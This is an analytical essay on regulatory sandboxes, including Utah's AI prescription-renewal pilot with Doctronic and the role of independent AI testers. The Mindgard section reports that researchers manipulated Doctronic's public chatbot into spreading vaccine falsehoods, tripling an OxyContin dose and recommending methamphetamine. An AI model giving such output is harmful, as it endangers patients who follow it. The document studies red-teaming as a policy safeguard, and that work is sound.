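Most entrants to the British sandbox are young and small. In Cornelli and colleagues' sample, the median firm was four years old in 2019 and about half the firms were in London, down from about 75% in the first cohort and 65% in the second. The FCA's *Innovation Insights* profiles applicants to the sandbox and to a related advice service. In 2025, 87% were start-ups with fewer than ten employees, and 91% were from the UK, about half of them in London. These figures cover applicants, so they do not show whether small firms predominate in the sandbox because the FCA favours them or because they submit most of the applications.

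Established companies also enter sandboxes. Cornelli and colleagues removed eight entrants that were, or belonged to, large or listed firms, including Lloyds and HSBC. Finextra's *FCA welcomes firms working on crypto-assets to latest sandbox cohort* counted five large firms, among them NatWest, in a cohort of 29. In South Korea, financial companies supplied 39 of the first 102 services in the national sandbox and fintech companies supplied 54, according to Kim's *One Year of Financial Sandbox*. These figures don't show whether incumbents have an advantage, because they include neither acceptance rates for large and small applicants in the same period nor information on which start-ups had a bank as an investor or partner.

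According to the FCA's *Theme 4*, a page of performance figures, 59% of the applications the FCA declined in 2025–26 failed the test of needing support and 58% failed the test of genuine innovation. A firm with a conventional product that needs no help from the regulator may be a safer business than one that gets in, so the FCA may not simply be admitting the firms most likely to succeed. But it also gives priority to firms that can apply for full authorisation within three months, which should favour the better organised. Selection could therefore make a sandbox look worse than it is in some years and better in others.

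Testing in several countries at once is harder still. Allen (2025), in *Regulatory Sandboxes*, describes a trial by an international network of financial regulators that required applicants to meet the criteria of every country they wanted to operate in. Of the 38 firms that applied, nine passed the assessment and two reached live testing, and the network has not run a second round.

Few AI sandboxes have published comparable numbers. The 12 systems in Spain's first group are too few for statistical analysis. The FCA's Supercharged Sandbox, for firms developing AI for finance, received 132 applications and supported 23 firms. It provides data, software and computing power, so it is closer to a technical testing environment than to a programme of legal relief. Across all the FCA's innovation services up to the end of 2023, 48% of applicants using AI were accepted, compared with 34% of all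 applicants. The FCA, at least, does not seem to have been unusually reluctant to accept AI firms.

### Consumer harm, safety and faults found

These studies measure funding, survival and patents, which are gains to firms. None measures harm to consumers, the safety of the products or the number of faults that testing revealed. Firms can gain while their customers are harmed; for example, a lender may survive longer because it overcharges people.

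Allen, a law professor who criticises sandboxes and warns against rushing into them for AI, reviewed ten years of evidence and concluded that it shows benefits for the participating firms but not for anyone else. Cornelli and colleagues, who reported the most favourable results, likewise wrote that their findings did not necessarily mean that sandboxes benefit society overall, and that it was too early to assess the effects on consumers or financial stability. *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (2025) also notes a "dearth of empirical research" on whether sandboxes work.

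The FCA says that in the first year it required some firms to hold extra capital, some to have security testers attack their systems, and some to have a qualified adviser check automated advice. It required firms that sent money abroad using digital currencies to guarantee refunds if the money was lost. These precautions are sensible, but the FCA's description does not show how often they prevented harm. One of the firms sending money abroad found that its transfers were between 5% and 50% cheaper than the best alternative. The lower prices would be a real benefit if they lasted, although the firm made the comparison itself.

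Regulators could produce better evidence from information they already request. Each firm in the British sandbox writes a final report on its test. The FCA could publish how many faults each test uncovered and how many were fixed before launch, without naming the firm. It could later compare complaints and compensation per customer with those for similar products not tested in the sandbox. For AI products, the equivalent measures would be the number of confirmed failures and how long they took to correct.

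### From choosing firms to choosing testers

The results for firms do not show that a sandbox would help independent AI testers, who do not need venture capital and whose success may cost the tested company money. A regulator that can identify viable payments businesses may not be able to identify good red-teamers. The British studies do not establish that the regulator can identify viable businesses either, because the screening effect could come from better firms applying.

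The selection effect does carry over to AI testing. Suppose a developer admits 20 experienced testers to an access programme, and they report twice as many faults as 20 people with ordinary accounts. The chosen testers may have found more faults even with ordinary accounts, but the developer could still advertise the result as proof that the programme works. A useful evaluation would estimate how many faults were found only because of the programme. It would also check whether the chosen testers avoided subjects that would embarrass the developer, which a count of faults would miss.

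Admission could also affect those left out. Cornelli and colleagues accept that investors may treat entry to the sandbox as a stamp of approval, and Allen worries that firms outside the sandbox will find it harder to compete as a result. An official list of approved testers could similarly make it easier for a company to dismiss even well-supported findings from anyone not on it.

Sandboxes can also be very small. The FCA has run its sandbox for ten years but accepted only 14 firms in the year to March 2026. It attributes the low acceptance rate to a rise in applications and to some firms using its other services. A programme of that size for testers could handle a few dangerous or technically demanding projects. If it had the same acceptance rate, nine out of ten applicants would need protection from another source. When there are more qualified testers than places, the body in charge could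 choose among them by lot, which would be fair to the applicants and give researchers a comparison group free of the selection effect.

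## What case histories show about capture in sandboxes

Utah officials promoted a company while they were supposed to be testing its AI system for renewing prescriptions. They refused the state medical board's request to suspend the test, but tightened its terms after critics complained. The case contains signs of regulatory capture but does not prove it. It also shows that a sandbox does little to help outside testers when nobody has planned for them.

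### Four signs of capture

Outsiders can rarely see whether officials intend to favor the firms they oversee. They have to infer it from conduct, and most suspicious conduct also has an innocent explanation.

| Sign | What outsiders can observe | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Promotion | Officials praise a participant or its product | They are telling the public about a new programme |
| Rules shaped by participants | The conditions follow the firm's own draft | The firm knows its product best, and officials checked the draft |
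| Admission sold as approval | The firm suggests to customers or investors that the regulator vouches for its product | The firm is truthfully reporting that it takes part |
| Discounted warnings | Officials reject or ignore evidence of a fault | The warning is wrong, or concerns a different product |

One sign alone is weak evidence. Several together are more persuasive, particularly if officials never decide anything against the firm.

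### The dispute over "riskwashing"

Allen, the law professor who reviewed ten years of sandbox evidence, argues that running a sandbox can distort a regulator's judgement. An agency that picks firms, guides them through their tests and advertises the programme has a stake in their success. Governments also compete to attract financial technology companies, which gives regulators another reason to be lenient. Her main evidence is that sandboxes have no proven benefits for anyone but the firms.

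Brown and Piroska (2022), in *Governing Fintech and Fintech as Governance*, use "riskwashing" to mean making a financial product look less risky than it is. They argue that sandboxes do this by associating a new product with a public authority. Customers who see that a regulator is involved may assume that it has dealt with the dangers. Their argument is about how sandboxes work as institutions, and they do not measure how many customers were misled.

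Funding for firms in the British sandbox rose more from foreign and first-time investors, which is some indirect evidence of riskwashing. The same pattern could also arise if the regulator's checks gave investors accurate information. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to know whether the firms turned out to be as safe as investors believed.

Supporters of sandboxes reply that a small supervised test exposes fewer people to harm than an ordinary launch, and Britain's FCA did attach extra precautions to some tests. This argument is strong when the firm could have launched anyway, but weaker when the product would have been illegal without the sandbox, because the test then exposes customers to a new risk. Utah's prescription pilot would have been illegal without the sandbox, so its defenders have to show that the benefits to patients justify the added risk.

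### Utah's agreement with Doctronic

Doctronic and the state signed their agreement in October 2025, and the pilot began in January 2026. The company's AI system may renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days if the drug is on an approved list, which originally had about 190 entries. It may not start a new treatment, change a dose or renew a controlled substance such as an opioid.

Human supervision was to decrease in three phases. For the first 250 patients, a doctor would approve every renewal before it reached a pharmacy. For the next 1,000, doctors would check every renewal after it was issued. After that, they would check a monthly sample of 5% to 10%. MedCity News' *The Saga of Utah's Rx Refill Bot* points out that the reviewing doctors are Doctronic's employees.

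Doctronic wrote many of the rules it has to follow. Its safety plan is part of the signed agreement, which the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy published as *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), and the legal relief depends on following that plan. The plan lists what Doctronic would measure in each phase, such as how often its doctors agreed with the AI, but sets no minimum results. To show that the system was accurate, Doctronic cited a study of 500 urgent-care consultations in which the AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of cases. Both of the company's chief executives co-wrote the study, and urgent care is a different task from renewing long-term prescriptions.

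All of this is normal for a sandbox, where the applicant usually proposes the test. The state says medical professionals reviewed the plan before launch and suggested many changes, many of which it adopted. Without the earlier drafts, outsiders cannot tell how much the reviewers changed.

The relief also extends to Doctronic's doctors. The state's licensing division agreed not to discipline a doctor merely for being the named prescriber on renewals the AI handled, provided the doctor had no direct contact with the patient. In its public answers about the pilots, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says the licensing standards for responsible professionals are "untouched". This claim is hard to reconcile with the text signed in October 2025.

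### How the state presented the pilot

The agreement states that it is not an endorsement, and it forbids Doctronic to mention it in advertising or the media without the office's written approval. These are sensible precautions against riskwashing, but they bind only the company. The Utah Department of Commerce's press release, *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026), described Doctronic as one of several "mission-driven companies" and included a statement from Doctronic's co-chief executive hoping that other states would follow Utah.

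Three months later, the department wrote to the medical board that it does "not promote any private company". The press release contradicts that claim and is the clearest sign of capture in the case. It is weak evidence that officials would ignore a danger, because governments routinely describe their own projects this way. But the release does make it harder for the same officials to admit later that the project was a mistake.

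### Mindgard's warning

Mindgard, a London company that sells tools for testing AI systems, examined Doctronic's public chatbot in January 2026. The researchers got it to spread false claims about vaccines, triple a dose of the painkiller OxyContin and recommend methamphetamine as a treatment. According to Axios' *Researchers trick a bot that prescribes meds*, they told Doctronic's support team on 23 January and received an automated message two days later saying the problem was resolved. On 27 January they reported that the faults remained and that they planned to publish. Doctronic closed that report two days later, and Mindgard published its findings in March.

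Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's co-chief executive, told MedCity News that Mindgard had tested a different system from the one in Utah. He said the Utah version could renew only what a doctor had already prescribed, and that it checked doses against outside databases. Peter Garraghan, Mindgard's founder, replied that his company could not prove or disprove that another version existed.

Mindgard had a commercial reason to seek publicity, but Doctronic did not deny that its chatbot had produced the text. Doctronic was probably right that no patient could have obtained OxyContin this way, because the drug was not on the list and a doctor was reviewing every renewal. Mindgard's results do not show whether a patient could get the Utah version to renew a listed drug that was no longer safe for her, which would have been a more relevant test.

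The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy acknowledged the findings in its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a page that includes a progress report from about three months into the pilot. The office wrote that the safeguards "substantially limit the likelihood of harm to typical users". This assurance is narrower than it seems, because red-teamers imitate atypical users, such as a patient who lies to get a drug. The office also reported no serious safety incidents and admitted that it did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

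The sandbox agreement excludes Doctronic's other services, including its public chatbot, although the company said it served tens of thousands of people a day. So the state could truthfully answer that the faults lay outside its pilot, and the people using the chatbot gained nothing from the sandbox's supervision.

### The medical board's request

In a letter on 20 April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) strongly recommended suspending the pilot immediately. Eleven of its 14 members signed it. They complained that they had heard of the agreement only after the system was in use, and argued that every prescription renewal requires a clinical judgement about doses, side effects and whether the drug still works. They also wrote that "AI or other financial motivations" had been allowed to override patient safety. Doctronic had promised in its plan to share its results with the board.

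The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), officials replied that a doctor was still approving every renewal because the pilot was in its first phase. They called the board's role advisory and suggested that its members had sidestepped the open meetings law by writing outside a public session. But they invited the board to review the pilot's data and comment on future proposals.

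Groups outside the board also raised concerns. The consumer group Public Citizen (2026) supported suspension in May and warned that human review could become occasional instead of continuous. In June the American College of Physicians (2026), which represents internal medicine doctors, called for strong safeguards. The Associated Press article *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reported that state and federal law technically did not allow AI to handle prescriptions, but that the Food and Drug Administration had signalled that it did not plan to step in.

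### The first results and the changes that followed

The state later released figures from the first phase, which ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot's renewal recommendations* summarises. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to a doctor. Doctors agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, before approving the rest. So in about six or seven of every 100 requests, the AI recommended a renewal that a doctor would not approve without more information. Doctors thought 31% of the referrals were overcautious.

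The office requires at least 95% agreement before it reduces supervision of newer pilots in which an AI system diagnoses patients and starts treatment. Doctronic's 91% would fall short, though its task is less risky. Officials reported in the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. If so, some of the disagreement reflects ordinary differences between doctors. None of these figures measures how the system performs when someone tries to deceive it.

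The office also made the pilot stricter. It removed two drugs, butalbital and flecainide, from the approved list. It had planned to consider ending the first phase after 250 prescriptions in total, but now requires 250 in each group of medications. Doctronic's list sorts its drugs into at least nine classes. If those are the groups, doctors would have to pre-approve at least 2,250 renewals before the whole list could leave the first phase.

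In May, officials at the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considered in their *Policy Memorandum* (2026) whether to require Doctronic to have access to patients' existing health records. They later told the board that they had improved the requirements on records and continuity of care. The board set up a working group that meets regularly with the office.

By October the state was expanding the programme. *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026) describes pilots in acne care and physical therapy after childbirth. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) reports that two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, had signed on. Besides the outside vetting of new proposals, the office says that independent firms and academic organisations stress-test the safeguards in pilots where AI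 starts treatment. Doctronic's first term ended in October, and it is not clear whether the office extended it or whether any group of drugs had reached the second phase.

### What outside testers could do

The agreement did not expressly require adversarial testing, but it did require Doctronic to report complaints, known harms and samples of the AI's work. Doctronic told Axios that its safety programme included adversarial testing. The office could have demanded the results, because the agreement let it request any relevant information. The agreement also let it prescribe further safeguards.

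The agreement also did not give independent testers access. To reach the Utah version, users had to verify their identity and show an existing prescription. A tester who was not a suitable patient would probably have had to give false information, which carries legal risks. The company and the state could therefore easily answer Mindgard by saying that its researchers had tested the wrong system, even though no outsider could properly test the Utah version.

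The agreement also promises testers no legal protection, although the state could have made such a promise a condition of entry. Mindgard may never have needed protection, since neither Axios nor MedCity News mentions a legal threat or an account ban.

Few parties could act on a finding. Doctronic could fix the fault, the office could end the agreement, and a pharmacist could refer an individual prescription to a doctor. The medical board had the most relevant expertise but could only advise.

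### Capture or an honest difference over risk

Officials and doctors could disagree about this pilot without either side being corrupt. The board compared the AI with a doctor who reassesses the patient at each renewal. Doctronic compared it with ordinary practice, saying that clinicians often renew prescriptions without contacting the patient. In its memorandum, the office also looked at the information doctors usually have when they renew a prescription. An AI system could be worse than a careful doctor but better than a rushed one, or than leaving the patient without medicine.

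The Next Web's *Utah let AI prescribe medicine* (2026) concedes that critics such as physicians' groups are not always disinterested about technology that could reduce demand for their services. Its main objection is to the choice of regulator because, even if every official involved acted honestly, a commerce office with a mandate to encourage AI has different incentives from an agency responsible for patient safety.

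The state's answer to the board was reasonable for the first phase, because suspension would have prevented little harm while a doctor approved each renewal. But it was a poor answer to the complaint that officials had left the board out, and it did not settle whether the later phases would be safe. Officials then gave the board a larger role and tightened the conditions for leaving the first phase. They also published the board's letter on the department's website, which a regulator trying to protect a favoured company would have had reason to avoid. The evidence better fits an office that was too enthusiastic and consulted too late than one that served Doctronic at the public's expense.

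### A regulator that objected to a participant's claims

The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau was stricter with Payactiv, a company that lets employees draw earned wages before payday. In December 2020 the bureau gave Payactiv a sandbox approval order, which protected it from liability under a federal lending law for the service it had described. In June 2022 the bureau told Payactiv it was considering ending the order because the company's public statements had wrongly suggested that the bureau endorsed its products. Payactiv then asked the bureau to end the order, saying it wanted to change its fees, and the bureau ended it on 30 June.

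The bureau published both the approval order and the order ending it, so outsiders can compare what it permitted with what it objected to. The case shows that a regulator can act when a firm presents admission to a sandbox as approval, although the company itself made the final request to end the order. By then the bureau also had a new director, who was more sceptical of such programmes than the leadership that had approved Payactiv. His views may explain the bureau's strictness better than anything in the sandbox's design. Leaders who had founded the programme might have let the statements pass.

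Regulators can also be strict about which firms they admit. The FCA rejects most applicants, but that is weak evidence of how it treats the firms it accepts.

### What case histories can and cannot prove

A case history can show that something is possible and how it happened. Payactiv shows that sandbox regulators can act against participants, and Doctronic shows that officials can promote a firm despite a no-endorsement clause. Neither case shows how common such conduct is. Journalists and campaigners write about disputes, so sandboxes without public disputes leave few records, whether they are well run or so captured that nobody complains.

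Motives are even harder to establish. A regulator who rejects a warning may be protecting a firm or may think the warning is wrong, and the public letter can be identical in both cases. Internal emails and earlier drafts would help, particularly if they showed officials accepting an argument from a sandbox participant after rejecting it from someone else. Researchers could also compare how one agency responds to the same kind of fault in firms inside and outside its sandbox.

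### Safeguards for each sign

Separate evaluators are the best remedy when officials promote a sandbox they supervise. The officials who recruit companies should not also decide whether a test has gone well enough to reduce supervision. Utah has brought in outside evaluators, but its AI office approves them and still controls the move to the second phase. A health department or a university would have less reason to defend the programme. The ban on promotional statements could also apply to the state until the results are in.

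Utah publishes its agreements, which helps outsiders see when participants have shaped the rules. Publishing the reviewers' objections and successive drafts would help further. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Contact Us* page says that application materials are protected records, which is fair for trade secrets but unnecessary for most safety conditions. Advisers should declare their financial interests. The state's healthcare advisory group includes a partner in a venture capital firm, who could have a stake in an applicant or its competitor. It also includes Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor whose article on the pilot was cited in Public Citizen's letter, so officials have not chosen only supporters of the industry.

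A firm is less likely to present admission to a sandbox as approval of its product if the regulator can end its relief for doing so, as Payactiv's case shows. Customers also need a plain statement that the regulator has not found the product safe. Doctronic had to tell users that they were dealing with AI and where to complain, but the agreement's list of required disclosures did not include a statement that the state had not endorsed the system.

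Outside testers are the most direct safeguard against warnings being discounted, provided they can test the version in the sandbox. A regulator could require each participant to supply test accounts with invented patients and promise not to sue or suspend testers who follow the rules. Testers should be able to send findings to the regulator as well as the company, so that an automated support system cannot close the matter. The regulator would then have to reply in writing by a fixed date.

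Someone outside the office that runs the sandbox also needs the power to intervene in a test. A veto would let doctors on a medical board block competition from AI, so the power to pause a test temporarily would be safer. With the power to halt the pilot for 30 days, for example, the Utah board could have made the state answer its objections before resuming, but it could not have ended the test alone.

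## Whether sandboxes have led to better rules

Sandboxes have produced guidance, recommendations and occasionally laws, but it is rarely possible to show that one improved a rule. The clearest documented link is between three Norwegian projects and a draft law on financial firms. No sandbox appears to have published red-team results that a rule-maker then used.

### Four questions to ask of a rule

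People disagree about what makes a rule better. A company may prefer one that is cheaper to follow, while its customers may prefer one that prevents more harm. Four narrower questions are easier to check against public documents:

1. Did a law, regulation or piece of official guidance change after the sandbox?
2. Does the official record of the change cite the sandbox's findings?
3. Does the change address a harm or burden that the sandbox revealed?
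4. Did the new rule hold up, meaning that it stayed in force and did what it was supposed to do?

Officials can cite a sandbox to support a decision they had already made, so a citation does not prove that the sandbox influenced the rule. Removing a burden also does not always improve a rule, since the burden may have protected someone. But a change that passed all four tests would be good evidence that regulators learn to write better rules from sandboxes.

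### Utah's law on mental health chatbots

Utah's AI office, which later admitted Doctronic to its sandbox, chose mental health as one of its first subjects. The office opened in the summer of 2024 and consulted local health providers, national mental health companies and start-ups, according to MultiState's *Utah's Measured Approach to Mental Health AI*. Late that year it announced its first sandbox agreement, with ElizaChat, which was developing a wellness app for schools to offer to teenage students. By the end of March 2025, Utah had enacted *H.B. 452* (2025), a law on mental health chatbots.

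Utah's mental health chatbot law requires a chatbot to disclose that it is an AI system and forbids its supplier to sell users' data. A violation can cost the supplier up to $2,500, as Epstein Becker Green's *Utah Law Aims to Regulate AI Mental Health Chatbots* explains. A supplier has a defence if it documented how it developed the chatbot, filed a written policy with the state's consumer protection division and was following that policy at the time. According to Wilson Sonsini's *Utah Enacts Mental Health Chatbot Law* (2025), the policy must require the supplier to involve licensed therapists in development, identify foreseeable harmful interactions and let users report them. It must also require testing before release and regularly afterwards, to ensure that the chatbot's output is no riskier than therapy with a licensed professional.

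Future of Privacy Forum's *Chatbots in Check* says that the office's consultations and the ElizaChat agreement "helped shape" the law. The think tank follows such laws and its account is credible, but it does not separate the agreement's influence from that of the consultations. Only a few months passed between the agreement and the law, too little time for the sandbox to produce much evidence about how teenagers fared with the app. More likely, the legislature learned from the negotiations, in which officials had to decide what conditions to impose on a real product. That was useful, but officials could have done it without a sandbox.

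Nevada also legislated on AI therapy in 2025. According to a summary from the Kansas Behavioral Sciences Regulatory Board, Nevada banned AI systems from providing mental healthcare, with fines of up to $15,000. This suggests that Utah might well have acted without ElizaChat, but that its AI office may have steered it towards conditions instead of a ban. It is too early to say which state's users are safer.

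The defence in Utah's law protects developers and rewards them for testing their own chatbots, but none of the conditions Wilson Sonsini lists requires them to give an outside tester access or to refrain from suing one.

### Complaints in Utah's legal services sandbox

Utah has an older sandbox for legal services, which its Supreme Court launched in 2020. American states generally forbid nonlawyers to own law firms or give legal advice. The court let approved organisations do both under supervision, hoping to make legal help more widely available. By January 2024 the sandbox had received 105 applications, authorised 51 organisations and suspended or terminated two, according to Austin Lawyer's *Bending the Rules*.

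This sandbox counted harm to customers, which the studies of financial sandboxes did not. The Utah Office of Legal Services Innovation's *Sandbox Complaint Form* lists three kinds of harm: a wrong or inappropriate legal result, a failure to exercise legal rights through ignorance or bad advice, and the purchase of a service the customer did not need. By the end of June 2022 the office had recorded 11 complaints, six of them about potential harm, or one harm complaint for every 3,892 services (Above the Law's *Legal Reforms In Utah & Arizona Made Law Better* (2022)). The office considered all 11 to have been satisfactorily resolved by the providers.

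The rate is reassuring, but complaints are a poor measure of bad legal advice. A client who loses a claim because nobody told her about a deadline may never learn that she had one. To find such errors, the office would need independent lawyers to review a random sample of cases. The figures also don't show that the sandbox became safer over time. IAALS, a legal reform institute, published early data showing one harm complaint per 1,500 services, but that rate was based on only two complaints.

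The court later narrowed the sandbox to organisations that could show they would reach people the legal market serves badly, and the Utah State Bar took over its administration. By 2025 only 11 organisations remained authorised. The complaint figures do not obviously explain such a large contraction, so the court must have considered something else, such as whether the newcomers were serving the people it wanted to help, which is a legitimate reason. Favourable safety data therefore do not automatically lead to a more permissive rule.

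Arizona changed its rules permanently instead of running a sandbox like neighbouring Utah, and by mid-2022 its Supreme Court knew of no complaints against the new kind of firm. LawNext's *Five Years After Reform, Stanford Study Offers Comprehensive Look at Legal Innovation* (2025) describes a study that follows both states, which makes it valuable for comparing reform with and without a sandbox. However, Utah collected complaints systematically from the firms themselves, so the absence of known complaints in Arizona may partly reflect less thorough collection.

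### From exit reports to a draft law in Norway

Norway's data protection authority, Datatilsynet, has run a sandbox since 2021, at first only for AI. Paul and Åm (2025), in *From watchdogs to partners in tech innovation*, studied its documents and interviewed three of its officials. The authority had completed 16 projects by the end of 2024, most lasting three to six months. It chose four of 25 applicants in the first round and four of 21 in the second. One official described the aim as "helping many by helping one", and participants must accept a public exit report. They get advice but no exemption from any law.

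The exit reports contain findings that companies might have preferred to keep private. In one project, a university gave 15 employees access to Microsoft's Copilot, an AI assistant that could read their emails and documents. If a student emailed to ask for special exam arrangements because of an illness, Copilot would process that health information. The university decided against full deployment. In another, police researchers wanted to build a system to detect adults who groom children in online chatrooms. The authority told them they had no legal basis for collecting live chat data to train it.

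Three later projects with financial organisations provide the clearest link between a sandbox and a proposed rule. One of them concerned tips from the public about suspected insurance fraud. Datatilsynet says that it drew on this project in its response to the Ministry of Finance's consultation on amending the Financial Institutions Act, and that the financial regulator used the same experience in its consultation draft. It says the same about projects with the banking group Eika and with Stø, which works on the electronic identity system BankID.

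However, the evidence extends only to draft amendments, and it is not clear whether they have become law. The companies or their advisers also wrote the final reports, and companies that want to use more data have an interest in describing the existing law as an obstacle. They may be right about fraud prevention, but a customer who falls under suspicion because of a false tip would want someone to have represented her interests too.

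Other Norwegian projects did not lead to new rules. The welfare administration, NAV, wanted to predict which people on sick leave would need a follow-up meeting. The data protection authority found that NAV lacked a sufficient legal basis for training the model and advised creating one. Paul and Åm report that apparently nothing had happened since, which surprised officials who knew how influential NAV is. They also question whether a data protection authority should treat data protection law as an obstacle to remove. They think the authority was right to publish its findings and refuse exemptions, but that informal interpretations agreed with participants can set precedents the public never debated.

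### Guidance from Britain and Spain

Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) runs the AI Airlock, a sandbox for medical AI. Its pilot ran from April 2024 to March 2025 with four companies. A second phase, which ended in March 2026, accepted seven of 51 applicants. MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026) gives the results and makes 31 recommendations.

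One participant was TORTUS, which turns a conversation between doctor and patient into clinical notes. With its guardrails off, about 39% of real-world notes contained output outside the product's intended purpose, compared with about 20% with them on. Under British law, whether software is a medical device depends largely on its intended purpose, so a product that starts to offer diagnoses may need stricter checks. The MHRA also warned that doctors may review AI output less carefully as they come to trust it, so a regulator should not assume that human review will stay as effective as it was at launch.

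Woodnewton, a research agency the MHRA hired to evaluate the second phase, found that participants liked the sandbox but most consistently wanted clearer guidance to come from it. One said the Airlock would prove its worth only once its lessons were included in official guidance and rules. The pilot had ended more than a year earlier, and its report had carried a notice that it was not formal guidance.

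A larger reform may now use some of the Airlock's findings. The Airlock shared its results with the National Commission on AI in healthcare, which the MHRA set up in September 2025. The Airlock had recommended a statutory basis for plans that let a company agree future software changes in advance. According to HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*, the Commission also wanted regulators to be able to authorise changes in advance. MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations* (2026) accepted all 44 of the Commission's recommendations on 6 October.

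The sandbox's contribution is hard to isolate. Regulators in several countries were already working on such plans before the Airlock studied them. *Recommendations for a future regulatory framework* (2026), from the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, credits a call for evidence, public events and professional roundtables, and its summary does not name the Airlock. The MHRA ran the sandbox, launched the Commission and received its advice, so agreement between the sandbox and the Commission is weaker confirmation than agreement between separate bodies.

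Before it had any results, Spain's government promised to turn its AI sandbox's conclusions into technical guides when it invited applications in December 2024 (Ministry for Digital Transformation and Public Service, *The Ministry for Digital Transformation and Public Service launches the first call*, 2024). The sandbox started in April 2025 with twelve high-risk AI systems, and AESIA (2025), Spain's AI supervisory agency, published the guides that December. There are 16 guides, including a manual of checklists, and none is binding, according to the OECD.

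The sandbox closed in June 2026 after receiving 44 applications, and 11 systems completed its three stages of training, adaptation and compliance checks (Spain's Ministry for Digital Transformation and Public Service, *Government successfully concludes Europe's first artificial intelligence sandbox*, 2026). The ministry also connects the sandbox with a bill that the government approved in May, which would allow more sandboxes and require authorities responsible for fundamental rights to take part in all of them. The requirement is sensible, but it would improve sandboxes rather than the rules for AI.

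Companies cannot yet show whether AESIA's guides help them comply, because the duties the guides explain have not taken effect. The EU also amended the AI Act seven months after AESIA published the guides.

### The cases compared

| Sandbox | What changed | Does the record cite the sandbox? | Harm or burden addressed | Has it held up? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utah, ElizaChat | A law on mental health chatbots | An outside account links them | Unsafe advice and misuse of data, though the app's trial had barely begun | Too early to say |
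| Utah, legal services | The court relaxed its rules for participants, then narrowed eligibility | Not clearly for the narrowing | Poor access to legal help | Still a pilot |
| Norway, three financial projects | Proposed amendments to the Financial Institutions Act | Yes, in two agencies' contributions | Legal obstacles that the companies reported | Not clear that they are law |
| Norway, sick-leave prediction | No traceable rule | – | The missing legal basis remains | – |
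| Norway, Copilot at a university | No traceable rule; the university held back | – | – | – |
| UK, AI Airlock | No traceable rule yet; accepted reforms overlap with its advice | The MHRA says it informed the Commission | Uncertainty about updates to medical AI | – |
| Spain, high-risk AI | 16 non-binding guides; a clause on sandboxes in a bill | Yes | Uncertainty about the AI Act | The duties have not taken effect |

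None of these cases passes all four tests. Most of the sandboxes are young, so this is not yet evidence of failure. The table is biased in their favour in one respect, because it covers only programmes that published enough to be traced, and a regulator that learned nothing from its sandbox would have little to publish.

### Why the link is hard to prove

The effect of sandboxes on rules is hard to judge, mainly because nobody can observe what legislators would have done without them. Governments open sandboxes in fields where they already expect to make rules, so a new rule often follows whether or not they learned anything from the sandbox. Rules also improve without sandboxes. For example, the copyright exemption for security researchers grew over several rounds of petitions and public argument.

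Participating companies also supply much of the evidence. The MHRA describes each Airlock case study as the "candidate's own exploration" of the regulatory problem, though experts questioned the results in workshops. Companies know their products best, but they are more likely to investigate a rule that costs them money than a harm that nobody has noticed. A sandbox may therefore reveal burdensome rules more reliably than harms.

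Confidentiality makes both problems worse. Under the European Commission's draft rules, authorities should share results so that regulators can learn from them, but must also protect confidential information. If a participant vetoes publication of its exit report, the authority may still put a general lesson in its annual report. Readers could then see that the authority recommends a change, but not whether the test supported it. Norwegian officials told Paul and Åm that they saw openness as an important difference between their sandbox and the planned European ones.

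Utah's general sandbox law, which covers many kinds of business, requires the agency whose rules were involved in a company's trial to state in writing what legal reform it recommends as a result, within 30 days of receiving the reports (FindLaw). This requirement would be more useful if the agency also wrote down, before the trial, which rule it expected to change and what result would change its mind. Anyone could then compare its views before and after.

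### The EU AI Act as a standing experiment

*Testbed Europe* (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, 2026) argues that the whole EU AI Act is a system for running experiments, because it determines where people may test AI, whose knowledge counts, how the lessons reach regulators and who bears the risk when the technology is uncertain.

The Act's text gives the argument some support. Article 57 lists "evidence-based regulatory learning" among the purposes of sandboxes and requires reports that include, where relevant, recommendations for revising the Act. Under Article 58, authorities should also help develop testing tools that serve the same purpose. Outside the sandboxes, the Act's research exemption ends when a product is released, even if the company calls it a "beta".

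The essay raises the concern that permanent experimentation makes the law less stable than it looks. A company could build its compliance system around one version of a duty and then find that the duty has changed because of a sandbox report. People affected by AI have a similar complaint, since a right is harder to rely on when it depends on the latest lesson from a sandbox.

The July 2026 amendments seem to support this. They extended real-world testing, made an EU-level sandbox possible and postponed the main duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system. But very few national sandboxes were open by then, so their findings can hardly have caused the changes. The instability in the rules so far has come from ordinary lawmaking. According to the essay, much of the system it describes is not yet operating, which limits what anyone can say about its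 effects.

Some revision is also desirable, because a rule written for the AI of 2024 may fit later systems badly. Companies could plan for changes that came at fixed intervals with published reasons. But calling the Act an "experiment" overstates what it does. An experiment needs a measurable outcome and a comparison, and a requirement to write reports provides neither. Without them, constant revision could create uncertainty while teaching the EU little.

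### What red-team results would add

To decide how strict a rule should be, a regulator needs both ordinary trials, which show how often a product fails people who use it as intended, and red teaming, which shows what can happen when people use it in other ways. Utah's chatbot law, for example, compares the risk of a chatbot's output with that of a human therapist. A chatbot could do well in thousands of routine conversations and still respond dangerously to a teenager who hides how unwell she is. Testers can pose as such a teenager to look for this failure before a real teenager encounters it. Independent testers also reduce the regulator's reliance on evidence from the company.

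The closest thing to a published red-team result from these sandboxes is in the Airlock report. TORTUS had a guardrail against prompt injection, which significantly reduced the product's drift beyond its purpose in a virtual environment. In real use it had no significant effect, because the users were not trying to manipulate the system. (A second safeguard, which removes invented content, worked in both settings and may account for the improvement in real-world notes.)

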